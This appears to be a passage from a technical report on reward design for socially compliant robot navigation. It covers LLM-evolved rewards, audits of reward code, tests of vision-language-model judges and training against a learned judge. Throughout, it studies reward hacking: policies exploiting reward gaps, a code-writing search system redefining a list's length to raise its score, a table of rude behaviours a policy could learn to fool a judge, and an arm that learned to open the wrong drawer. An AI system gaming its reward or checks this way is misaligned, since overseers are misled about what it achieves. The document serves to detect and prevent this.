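All three rewards written by a language model gave a higher intrusion time ratio than the hand-designed one, in both settings. *EvoNav* lists the ratio among its secondary metrics and does not discuss the rise, so treating the last column as a warning is an inference from the table. Based on one example scene, the paper describes the robot as giving crowds "wider berths", but the average minimum distance to people fell from 0.44 to 0.42 metres with randomisation and from 0.43 to 0.40 without it. These changes are small, and the robot may well have kept its distance in the example scene while passing closer to people elsewhere.

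### What the language model was optimising

According to the appendix to *EvoNav*, the language model received the success rate, navigation time, path length, intrusion time ratio and social distance after every round of stages two and three. Intrusion rose despite this feedback. The collision rate, which was not reported to the model, fell, probably because a robot that collides cannot also succeed.

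The language model received the intrusion ratio, but the refinement prompt did not name intrusion as something to reduce. The prompt asked for progress, safety, completion, efficiency and stability, and warned against penalising reasonable detours too heavily. No rule rejected a candidate reward whose intrusion ratio had doubled. The team tested the reward after each stage but reported only success, collisions and timeouts, so the published results do not show when the ratio began to rise.

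CARD has a similar gap. Sun and colleagues let it skip training for a new reward unless successful trajectories score higher than failed ones. In the strict form of this test, the worst success must beat the best failure:

min r̄(τ⁺) > max r̄(τ⁻),

where r̄ is the average reward per step, τ⁺ is a successful trajectory and τ⁻ a failed one. In practice, they accept a reward if enough of the comparisons come out right. The test never compares two successes, so a delivery that crowds a patient and one that waits for the patient pass equally well. In their own experiments, the language model received returns, success rates and the values of individual reward terms, but no social measure. That was reasonable for robot arms working alone.

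### Why the ratio might have risen

The baseline needs checking first. For CrowdNav++, *EvoNav* gives exactly the same average navigation time, path length, intrusion ratio and social distance as Liu and colleagues published in 2022. But Liu and colleagues calculated intrusion from people's true future positions, whereas *EvoNav* defines it by their predicted positions. If *EvoNav* reused the 2022 figures, the change in definition could account for some of the rise in intrusion ratio. Scoring all four policies with the same program would show whether it does. The three newer rewards are easier to compare with one another, and the most successful of them had the highest intrusion ratio in both settings.

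The shorter crossing time explains little of the increase in the intrusion ratio. Changed routes could raise the ratio by getting the robot across faster, since the same intrusion time would take up a larger share of each episode even if the robot were no ruder at any given moment. But without randomisation, the average successful crossing took 17.64 seconds with CrowdNav++ and 17.01 with the evolved reward. Multiplying these times by the ratios gives roughly 0.54 and 1.51 seconds of intrusion per crossing. If the robot had still intruded for 0.54 seconds, the shorter crossing would have raised the ratio only from 3.06 to about 3.2 per cent.

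The robot must have intruded more in crossings that it would have completed anyway. The new policy may also survive difficult crossings that used to end in a collision, and these may involve more intrusion, but there are too few of them to explain the whole increase. With randomisation, the success rate rose by only 3.87 percentage points. For those extra successes alone to raise the average ratio from 4.18 to 7.71, the ratio in them would have to rise by about 91 percentage points. Without randomisation, the required rise exceeds 100 points, which is impossible.

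A trade-off fits the figures better, though it seems to be between intrusion and path length rather than intrusion and success. The evolved reward shortened the average path by 0.9 metres with randomisation and by 2.5 metres without it, and a shorter route through a crowd tends to cross more people's paths. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) tested the opposite change by adding a reward term that penalises moving deeper into people's personal space. They trained two kinds of network in two simulated settings. In the corridor setting, adding the term to the training of Liu and colleagues' network cut the time the robot spent within 0.45 metres of someone from 10.9 to 5.5 per cent. Its success rate rose from 72 to 74 per cent, and its average path grew from 15.4 to 16.2 metres.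 In the other three comparisons, the robot also intruded less and took longer paths, and its success rate rose by 1 to 20 percentage points.

These results suggest that a robot can reach its goal reliably without intruding more, but weighting the new term too heavily lowered the success rate. Soualhi and colleagues also calculated their social measures only from successful episodes, and used people's current positions instead of future ones.

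A likely cause is that the seed keeps the rewards for arrival and progress and the penalty for collision, but drops Liu and colleagues' penalty for entering predicted positions. The dropped penalty is very close to what the intrusion ratio measures, so CrowdNav++ had an advantage on that measure. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with neither predictions nor the penalty, its intrusion ratio was 16.13 per cent with randomisation. The ratios for the evolved rewards fall between that figure and the baseline's, so these rewards may have recovered part of what the seed left out.

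Nobody asked pedestrians whether they would accept a little more intrusion from a robot that collides less often, so it is unclear whether the search made a good trade or raised its score at their expense, which would be reward hacking. The figures show only that the selection process allowed a large rise in a social measure it was already tracking.

The rise is harder to interpret because people in this simulator, as in that of Liu and colleagues, never react to the robot. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained around people who ignore the robot with policies trained around people who make room for it. The first kind took needlessly long paths when people made room, and the second collided when they did not. A policy that adjusted its caution to the people nearby took paths 16.7 per cent shorter than the first kind and succeeded 14.9 percentage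 points more often than the second. The benefit and harm of a close pass therefore depend partly on how the simulated people behave.

### Two levels of optimisation

As in Eureka, the policy can exploit gaps in the reward code, and the search can exploit the metric used to select candidates. These failures can occur separately, so the search can select a reward that looks good only on that metric even if every policy trained on it does exactly what the code specifies.

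*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) demonstrated both problems in a small grid world, without a language model. A program earns reward for satisfying simulated needs, such as seeing something new or opening a door, and the search adjusts twelve numbers that set how much reward each gives. The three best candidates from the main search method scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, but only between 0.50 and 0.60 on new random seeds. Luck may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, since the finalists from a simple random search scored higher on new seeds than they had during the search.

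Metoyer then retrained agents on the selected reward after adding an action, absent during the search, that satisfied every need at once without penalty. The agents collected almost the maximum reward the code could give, but only 4 of 20 training runs learned the task, compared with 20 of 20 without the action. Metoyer writes, "A selection environment can only select against failures it contains." If nobody in a corridor simulator stops to chat, the search cannot reject a reward that lets the robot drive between two people in conversation.

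Chance also affects the results of stage two of *EvoNav*. With 50 test episodes and a true success rate of 90 per cent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a candidate can easily look better or worse than it is. With the 500 episodes of stage three, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

A language model that writes code can also find shortcuts that a search over twelve numbers cannot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A second model reviewed each experiment for common loopholes before the search began. This helped, but reward hacks remained common. An engineer should therefore run generated reward code in a separate process that cannot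 alter the simulator or the evaluation program.

### An audit for reward code

The audit should begin before the search, while nobody has a favourite candidate. The engineer writes down the test cases, the social measures and the largest acceptable decline in each. Metoyer similarly published the protocol, including the final tests, before running the search.

The engineer then reads every term of the code and asks what quantity it measures, in what units, and what behaviour would maximise it. The seed as printed in *EvoNav* shows how much this can reveal. Its comments and variable names suggest a reward for approaching the goal, but the last line returns

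2 × (distance from the start to the previous position − length of the last step).

This formula does not include the goal. A robot standing still ten metres from its start would earn 20 points at every step, twice the bonus for arriving, as long as it triggered neither the goal test nor the collision test. Both tests are also wrong, because the code takes the robot's radius from the last number in its position, which is its y coordinate. At y = 6, the code counts the robot as having reached any goal less than six metres away. The printed listing may differ from the code that the team ran, and the search later rewrote this seed. The paper describes the evolved rewards only in words, so readers cannot check the winning reward's code in the same way.

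Reading does not show how the terms add up over a whole episode. The next step is to run the code on short hand-made trajectories in pairs, one polite and one rude, and compare the totals. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven gave the crash a higher total. The corridor needs its own pairs:

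| Better episode | Worse episode | Likely fault if the worse one ties or wins |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a patient at 1.2 m | Makes the same pass at 0.5 m | No distance term, or too small a weight |
| Waits for a wheelchair to pass | Squeezes past and arrives four seconds sooner | Progress outweighs giving way |
| Overtakes a patient once | Follows the patient at 1.25 m down the ward | A distance threshold with no limit on time |
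| Stays at its charging dock | Sets off and hits someone halfway | Collision penalty too small |
| Delivers the linen | Circles near the door without arriving | Progress that the robot can collect repeatedly |

Each pair should differ in as little as possible, so that a wrong result points to one term. The engineer can summarise the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used to help people tune rewards:

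σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs on which the code and the human agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X₀ the number that only the code ties, and Y₀ the number that only the human ties. With 14 agreements, 2 disagreements and 4 ties by the code alone, σ is 0.67. The results for individual pairs are more useful than σ, because a tie usually means that the code lacks a variable, while a disagreement suggests a wrong sign or weight.

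Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners each to tune a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the practitioner had seen how well the reward agreed with the pairs while tuning, and 20 per cent if not. The study was small and did not involve social behaviour, but it suggests that checking a reward against pairs can improve it before any training run.

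A further test from Knox and colleagues reveals how much risk a reward tolerates. For a ten-metre crossing, Liu and colleagues' reward pays about 20 points for progress and 10 for arriving. A crash halfway earns 10 points for progress and loses 20. Leaving aside discounting and the penalty for predicted positions, a success is worth about 30, a crash −10 and standing still 0. If p is the chance of success, setting out breaks even when

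30p − 10(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.25. The code would therefore score a robot that hits someone on 70 per cent of its trips above one that never leaves its dock. Good training can still produce a much safer policy, as it did for Liu and colleagues, but no hospital would choose that exchange rate. An engineer could find it in a few minutes with a pencil.

Hand-made tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that manually checking whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests generating critical scenarios automatically. The corridor has the same problem on a smaller scale, so at least one social measure has to stay out of the search. The language model should not receive its value or see its definition in the prompt, and nobody should use it to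 choose between candidate rewards. In *EvoNav*, the intrusion ratio and social distance were both part of the feedback, so neither could serve as an independent check. Possible measures for the corridor include the shortest time to a possible collision, how abruptly the robot moves, and how far people deviate from the path they would have taken without it.

A search that uses human judges still needs a held-out measure. *REvolve* (Hazra and Sygkounas, 2025) used human judgements in place of an automatic fitness function and ranked the candidates with Elo ratings, as in chess. Human judges can take account of manners that no formula covers, but the search then optimises for whatever impresses them in the clips they see. Because their votes are the selection metric, the held-out measure has to come from somewhere else.

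Finally, the engineer compares the held-out measure before and after the search. The same program should score the starting reward, the best candidate from each stage and a good hand-written reward, using new episodes that were not used in the selection. The engineer should report results for all episodes and for successful ones separately, since either can hide a change in the other.

The comparison should also include people who react to the robot and people who do not. If intrusion falls only when people can react, the engineer should check whether they are just getting out of the robot's way. Training around people who never react can be a sensible choice. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), a policy trained on replayed recordings of pedestrians remained reliable when the test pedestrians reacted. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via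 Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) hides the robot from simulated people during training, so that it has to do all the avoiding, and makes it visible for testing.

If the held-out measure worsens by more than the agreed limit, the engineer can restore the missing term, as Soualhi and colleagues' results suggest, or ask people to rate the trained robot. Once the engineer has used the held-out measure to make a correction, that measure is part of the search, so the next audit needs a different one.

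## Measuring what the judge perceives in social scenes

An engineer can read the terms of a reward function written in code, but can see only the answers of a VLM judge. To find out what the judge perceives, the engineer has to show it clips and compare its answers with those people have already given to the same questions. None of the tests described here included training a policy against the judge, so the results show which mistakes a judge makes, but not whether a robot would learn to exploit them.

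### Building the test

The clips should come from the robot's own cameras, at the height, angle and frame rate that the judge will get in training. A VLM that interprets a phone video of the corridor well may do worse on footage from knee height, which shows mostly a patient's legs. The clips also need to include plenty of bad behaviour. If only 5 per cent of them show a rude robot, a judge that approves of everything is right 95 per cent of the time. Robots in ordinary service may not be rude often enough, so someone may have to stage it. For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a researcher steered a rubbish-bin robot around a university café for five days. The researcher sometimes made it approach people from behind or interrupt their conversations, but it always moved slowly and never touched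 anyone.

Several people then independently answer questions about each clip. Separate questions should cover where people are (is the patient to the robot's left?), how they move (did the gap shrink?) and what happened socially (did the robot give way?). If the only question is whether the robot was polite, a wrong answer from the judge could mean it missed the patient or misjudged the robot's manners, and these problems need different fixes.

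One group of raters should see the same frames as the judge, so that any disagreement with the judge shows that it has misread the footage. But these raters can't see what the camera misses, which is how the hovering hand fooled OpenAI's evaluators. A second group should therefore have better evidence, such as footage from a ceiling camera, or consist of the people the robot passed. Where the two groups disagree, the robot's footage probably lacks the necessary information, and a better VLM will not supply it.

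Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, provide similar labels for 1,117 videos of real robots, recording both the state of the task and the evidence available to the camera. They also provide sets of contrasting clips that separate the condition a reward is meant to credit from the cues that usually accompany it. A robot giving way in a corridor usually stops, so a useful contrast would pair a robot that stops to let a wheelchair through with one that stops because its planner has frozen in the doorway.

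The judge's score means little without baselines. One baseline gives the same answer every time, another applies a few hand-written rules to tracked positions, and a third is a single human rater compared with the rest of the panel. If the rules do as well as the VLM at judging whether the gap shrank, reward code should handle that question. With 100 clips for one type of question and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so comparing types of question takes several hundred clips in total.

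Before seeing the results, the engineer should also set a limit on false positives for each type of rude behaviour. Training can push the policy towards whichever type the judge gets wrong, even if the judge is accurate on average.

### Sixty scenes from a campus

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this procedure. They chose 60 crowded scenes from recordings of robots that people had steered around a university campus. The scenes last 2.5 seconds each, at four frames a second, and contain between six and seven people on average. A tracking program marked people with numbered circles and drew a map of each scene from above.

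The test has 4,968 multiple-choice questions, twelve about each of 399 marked people and three about each scene. The researchers recruited 153 participants online, and at least five of them answered the questions for each scene. The VLMs received the same pictures and almost the same instructions as the participants.

The main measure is the probability of agreement:

PA = (1/N_Q) Σ_q (1/N_H) Σᵢ 1[A_q = A_q,i].

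N_Q is the number of questions and N_H the number of people who answered each one. A_q is the answer under test, A_q,i is person i's answer, and 1[·] equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose five people watch the robot meet a patient. Three answer that it was yielding and two that it was avoiding the patient. "Yielding" then scores 0.6, "avoiding" scores 0.4 and any other answer scores 0. A judge can give only one answer, so it can score at most 0.6 on this question. The most common human answer gets the highest possible score on every question, and its average over the whole test was 0.74, so no judge could score higher than that overall.

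| Source of the answers | All questions | Position | Movement | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average participant | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
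| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A second measure divides the score on each question by the highest possible score for that question. By this measure, o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 0.82 and the rules scored 0.84. The best VLM therefore agreed with the panel slightly more often than a typical participant did, but slightly less often than a short list of rules did.

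The ceiling depends partly on the size of the panel. If five people guessed at random on a yes-or-no question, the most common answer would still get 69 per cent of the votes on average. An engineer can avoid this inflation by using half of a larger panel to find the most common answer and the other half to measure how many people agree with it.

These simple rules label a person as left, ahead or behind according to sideways offset. If the person's path crosses the line from the robot to its goal, the rules classify the person as in the way and the robot as avoiding them. The rules need positions from a tracker, and when Munje and colleagues checked their tracker against another dataset, it was off by 0.67 metres on average. An error of that size could put a patient on the wrong side of the 1.2-metre limit for personal space.

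The results for individual questions show how averages can mislead. LLaVa-Next-Video, an open model, scored only 0.05 on where a person was at the start of the clip but 0.75 on whether that person affected the robot's movement, slightly above o4-mini's 0.73. It probably didn't work out the second answer from the scene, given how badly it did on the first. More likely, it nearly always answered "no", which would usually match the raters if most people in a crowded scene don't affect the robot. A constant-answer baseline would show how much of a score comes from this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

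The answers that would matter most for a reward are rare. When asked how the robot was treating a given person, o4-mini chose "not considering" 84 per cent of the time and "yielding to" only about 3 per cent. No rater had chosen "yielding to" in 57 per cent of the cases where o4-mini did, or in 85 per cent of the cases where GPT-4o did. These last two percentages are based on few cases, but a corridor reward would give credit for yielding, so these mistakes would be false positives. Over all questions, 6.4 per cent of o4-mini's answers matched no rater, rising to 9.3 per cent at blind corners, which are common in hospitals.

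Errors about position seem to cause some of the social errors. Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers about position and movement, then asked it the social questions again. Its agreement with human answers rose from 0.64 to 0.78 on whether a person affected the robot, and from 0.51 to 0.60 on what the robot was doing in relation to that person. One of the supplied answers, about whether the person was in the way, could have revealed much of what the social questions asked. The researchers report that scores still rose, but less sharply, in a further test designed to address this. A builder could therefore give the judge tracked positions along with the video.

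*HRIBench* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) set a task closer to a judge's. It asked 11 VLMs to pick the most socially appropriate of the coloured paths drawn on frames from a real navigation dataset. The best model, o3, was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 96 per cent for a human expert. In their written reasoning, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the paths and the people and gave a sensible general account of good manners, but they often misjudged where the paths ran in relation to the people. Only one expert answered the navigation questions, so the 96 per cent does not show how much people would disagree.

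All these VLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about a judge chosen today. Both teams have released their questions, so an engineer can test the intended judge on them before using it. A good result on campus scenes would not show how well the judge perceives scenes in the hospital corridor.

### Written descriptions and video

Some earlier results looked much better because the models were given written descriptions of the scenes instead of video. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three studies of human-robot interaction with language models in place of the participants. In one, people had watched 16 videos and rated possible next actions for the robot, such as apologising, explaining itself or asking for help. GPT-4 rated the same actions from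 written descriptions, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on average. In another, which asked how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, the average correlation was 0.83.

The remaining study compared people's ratings of the same act by a robot and by a human. GPT-4 tended to give the robot and the human the same score. Its correlation with the differences people reported was 0.64 for intentionality, but only 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. A judge with this weakness might approve of a robot doing something patients would accept only from a nurse.

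GPT-4 also rated robot behaviour 1.3 points more desirable than people did, on a scale from −5 to 5. On a five-point scale, it overrated statements about what was happening and what the robot would do next by 1.8 points. Wachowiak and colleagues used a rank correlation, which ignores a constant shift. A judge that added 1.3 points to every corridor pass would still rank the passes correctly, but any fixed threshold would accept more bad ones. An error that favours one kind of behaviour, such as speech, is worse because a policy could raise its score by talking more.

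When the team replaced the written descriptions with video frames and transcripts of the dialogue, the correlation in the first study fell from 0.82 to 0.57. GPT-4's vision model described only half of the videos correctly. It mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp. When the robot took an inefficient path, the model described the arrival but not the detour. It also missed that a robot drove so close to people that they had to step aside. The written description of what appears to be the same scene states that the robot drove between two people in conversation and made them step back, so the person who wrote it had already identified what the model needed to recognise in the video.

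GPT-4 is long out of date, so the size of these errors is only of historical interest. But a high score on written scenarios still doesn't show that a model can judge camera footage.

### Distance, gaze and conversation

Bu and colleagues tested perception on footage from their café. Simple detectors flagged moments when someone turned their gaze or the robot came within 1.2 metres of a person. A clip of a few seconds then went to a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote a timed log of the person's behaviour and recommended that the robot approach, leave or keep probing.

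The VLM handled 14 of the 17 proximity cases correctly, but its log was right in only 65 of the 108 gaze cases (60 per cent). The models that Shi and colleagues tested also had trouble telling where a person was looking, though they recognised gestures well. The best model scored 0.48 on non-verbal cues, against 0.98 for a human expert.

In the café, the VLM recommended the right action in 79 or 80 of the 108 gaze cases, depending on how the team prompted it. Its log of the person's behaviour was right less often, so in at least 14 cases it recommended a suitable action after misdescribing what the person did. That may be good enough for choosing an action, but if the VLM were supplying a reward, the same errors would reward the robot for responding to a glance that never happened.

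These figures are probably somewhat too high. An expert who had helped label the footage read the VLM's answers and then judged whether they were correct, counting probing as correct whenever the scene was ambiguous. The proximity cases were also designed to be easier, with few subtle cues.

A robot's social behaviour also includes conversation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, collected 403 videos of people talking with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in homes and student dormitories. Three trained annotators marked the robot's social errors and the moments when it behaved competently. In one error, the robot kept talking after the user had left the room. When annotators labelled the same segment, they agreed 91 per cent of the time.

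*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, October 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a Google model specialised for robots, on part of this dataset. The model had to label each segment as an error, a competent moment or neither, so random guessing would score 33 per cent. It was right 29.6 per cent of the time from the transcript alone and 31.1 per cent with one still frame added. GPT-4o-mini, a much older general model, had scored 26 per cent from transcripts.

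Both models tended to answer "competent", even for stretches of conversation that the annotators had left unmarked. A judge with this bias would reward a robot for unremarkable behaviour. On a second task, naming the social attribute involved, such as engagement or the user's intention, adding the frame to the transcript lowered Robotics-ER's score from 38.2 to 34.2 per cent. Weiner and Korpan followed the benchmark's rule of keeping only labels on which the annotators agreed. This gives clean targets but removes the awkward encounters that people disagree about, and a trained robot will meet many of those. The robot in these videos stays on its table, so the results don't cover passing people or yielding to them.

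### Perception in current models

General tests suggest that the newest models see much better than those of 2024 but are still unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 tasks that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to get every variant in a group right on every try. Across the models tested, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on text.

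The team built these tasks around questions that at least one recent model had failed, so the error rate on ordinary images may be lower. The drop from one try to many still matters, because a judge can receive thousands of nearly identical clips in a training run. The engineer should therefore submit every test clip several times. A mirrored copy also helps, because the correct answer to "is the patient on the left?" should switch, and the models Shi and colleagues tested often confused left with right.

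Models still often fail on harder visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions that people can solve by looking, and the best of eight models answered 65.6 per cent of them correctly in at least one of three tries. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example involving social roles. A photograph shows people around a light aircraft whose open access panels indicate that they are a crew preparing it. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each mistook the crew for visitors on all three attempts.

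The company chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A model judging a robot's behaviour in a corridor makes similar inferences whenever it has to distinguish a nurse waiting to get past from a visitor reading a noticeboard. Repeating the question did not expose the error here, and asking another of these models to check the first would not expose it either.

### Wording, camera and frame rate

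A judge's answer can also depend on how the engineer phrases the question. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Rewording the instruction could substantially change the progress score a VLM gave to identical behaviour, and sometimes turned a failure into a success. This instability grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically to score robot episodes were much more stable. *GridWM-Judge* reports similar instability in simple grid worlds, where verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and the way the scene was drawn.

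*D&A* (2026) scores the same episodes of each manipulation task under ten wordings of its instruction. None of these recordings tests social behaviour, but the check is easy to apply to social scenes. For the corridor, "the robot gave way to the patient" and "the robot let the patient go first" should produce nearly the same scores. If rewording the prompt changes the score more than replacing a polite pass with a rude one, the judge is not ready to supply a reward. The policy can't alter the prompt, but it can learn whatever behaviour scores well under the engineer's chosen wording. Averaging scores over several wordings would make this harder, but it would require more queries.

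Bu and colleagues found that other instructions in the prompt also affected the VLM's logs. The logs improved when the prompt asked the VLM to give a time for each piece of evidence, and got worse when it forced the VLM to commit to its most confident answer.

The choice of camera view affects some models' results more than others'. When Munje and colleagues removed the overhead map, GPT-4o's agreement on movement questions fell from 0.51 to 0.44, while Gemini 2.0 stayed at 0.46 and LLaVa-Next-Video rose slightly. Shi and colleagues filmed gestures from two robots of different heights, and in some clips the person was signalling to somebody outside the picture. A judge can easily mistake that signal for one meant for the robot. The test should therefore include clips in which the important person is partly or wholly out of view, and it should accept "cannot tell" as a correct answer.

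The frame rate determines whether an event appears in the judge's input at all. Wachowiak and colleagues used one frame every three seconds. If a robot and a patient approach each other at one metre a second each, the gap closes by six metres between frames, so the video could miss the entire pass. The researchers checked that people could still follow the events in their reduced videos, and a corridor test needs the same check. SHREC supplies one frame per second, which is too few to show reliably that a robot yielded one second late.

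Sampling a fixed number of frames can also hide brief events in long clips. For models that take images, Lee, Kim and colleagues spread 15 frames evenly over each segment. For a 15-second delivery, this would give about one frame a second, so a one-second shove would usually appear. For a 60-second delivery, it would give one frame every four seconds, and the judge would miss the shove about three times in four. A robot could then hide brief rudeness by taking longer over its trip. The engineer can check for this by scoring each clip at several frame rates and starting the sampling at different moments.

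### Behaviours that a policy could learn

Each of these weaknesses suggests a behaviour that the engineer can stage and film before training. If the judge scores the clip well, the policy could learn to exploit the weakness. "Predicted" in the last column means that the behaviour follows from a measured or plausible error, but none of the tests above showed a policy learning it.

| Weakness of the judge | Evidence | Behaviour that a policy could learn | Status |
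|---|---|---|---|
| Reports yielding where no rater did | Munje and colleagues | Slows briefly, then pushes through | Predicted |
| Confuses where paths run in relation to people | Shi and colleagues | Cuts across a patient on a path that looks clear to the judge | Predicted |
| Misses people being forced aside | Wachowiak and colleagues | Drives at people until they make room | Predicted |
| Overrates spoken commentary | Wachowiak and colleagues | Announces every movement, all day | Predicted |
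| Notes the arrival but not the detour | Wachowiak and colleagues | Wanders along the corridor before delivering | Predicted |
| Misreads gaze | Bu and colleagues | Keeps approaching patients who have looked away | Predicted |
| Labels unremarkable conversation as competent | Weiner and Korpan | Makes bland small talk and ignores what the patient needs | Predicted |
| Changes its verdict with the wording | Jeung and colleagues | Satisfies the phrase "stop for the patient" by stopping in the doorway | Predicted |
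| Receives too few frames | Arithmetic from the frame rates above | Squeezes past quickly, or prolongs the trip so that fewer frames show it | Predicted |
| Cannot judge depth from one angle | OpenAI's simulated robot hand | Passes too close where the camera hides the gap | Hovering observed with human judges; corridor version predicted |

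## Testing the reward on the initial policy's failures

A judge can mis-score many kinds of behaviour, but training will favour only some of these mistakes. In *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues derive a rule for predicting which ones. The rule needs only episodes from the initial policy, before any training against the judge, and the judge's scores for them. Their experiments used a robot arm, mostly in simulation, with nobody nearby, so applying the rule to a robot in a corridor is an extrapolation.

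### The wrong drawer

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer started partly open. An episode counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. Luo and colleagues assigned these labels using the simulator's record of how far each drawer had moved. The judge never received this record.

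The judge was Robometer, the scoring model from Liang and colleagues. It received eight frames of each episode with the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, and each training run then used 5,040 episodes. Every trained policy attempted the same 512 test episodes as the initial one. For comparison, the team ran the same training with the true signal, the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

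| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True signal from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Training against Robometer raised the success rate to 27 per cent but added roughly one wrong-drawer failure for every extra success. Both figures rose in all five Robometer runs. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have had no reason to stop training. With three more runs per reward on a second machine, Robometer's policies ended with 8.3 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than those trained on the true signal, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.0 to 11.6.

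RoboReward-8B is the larger of the two models that Lee and colleagues trained. Liang and colleagues had already reported that a RoboReward model often gave the top score when a robot picked up the wrong object, and their own model had a similar fault.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the policies trained against Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and those trained on the true signal in 10.0 per cent. Their success rates, in the same order, were 10.8, 17.5 and 20.0 per cent. The gap in wrong-drawer rates between the two trained groups could plausibly be between 4 and 25 percentage points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than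 any of the three trained on the true signal.

### Why the usual checks passed

Before training against a judge, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every success above every failure gets 1.

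On the initial policy's 512 episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-drawer openings. In most of the other 352 the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily told these from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914. Against wrong-drawer openings alone the figure was 0.539, little better than tossing a coin. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

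(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues rescored stored episodes under different instructions to find out what the scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", every kind of episode averaged below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for those in which it had opened the top one. Robometer could recognise that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

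This was a gap in its training data. The mismatched videos it had learned to reject showed other tasks. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it matched unseen videos to the right instructions better than any competing method, but a video of a different task is much easier to reject than one of the same action on the neighbouring drawer. A model that judges social behaviour could have the same gap if its bad examples all show collisions and its good ones all show smooth passes, because a smooth pass can still be rude.

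### Deriving the rule

Reinforcement learning methods often limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. In an idealised form, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where τ is an episode, r(τ) is its reward and π₀ is the initial policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over episodes from π. It is zero when both policies produce every episode equally often, and it grows as they diverge. β is the price of diverging, so a small β means strong optimisation.

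This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the average of exp(r(τ)/β) over episodes from the initial policy, and define

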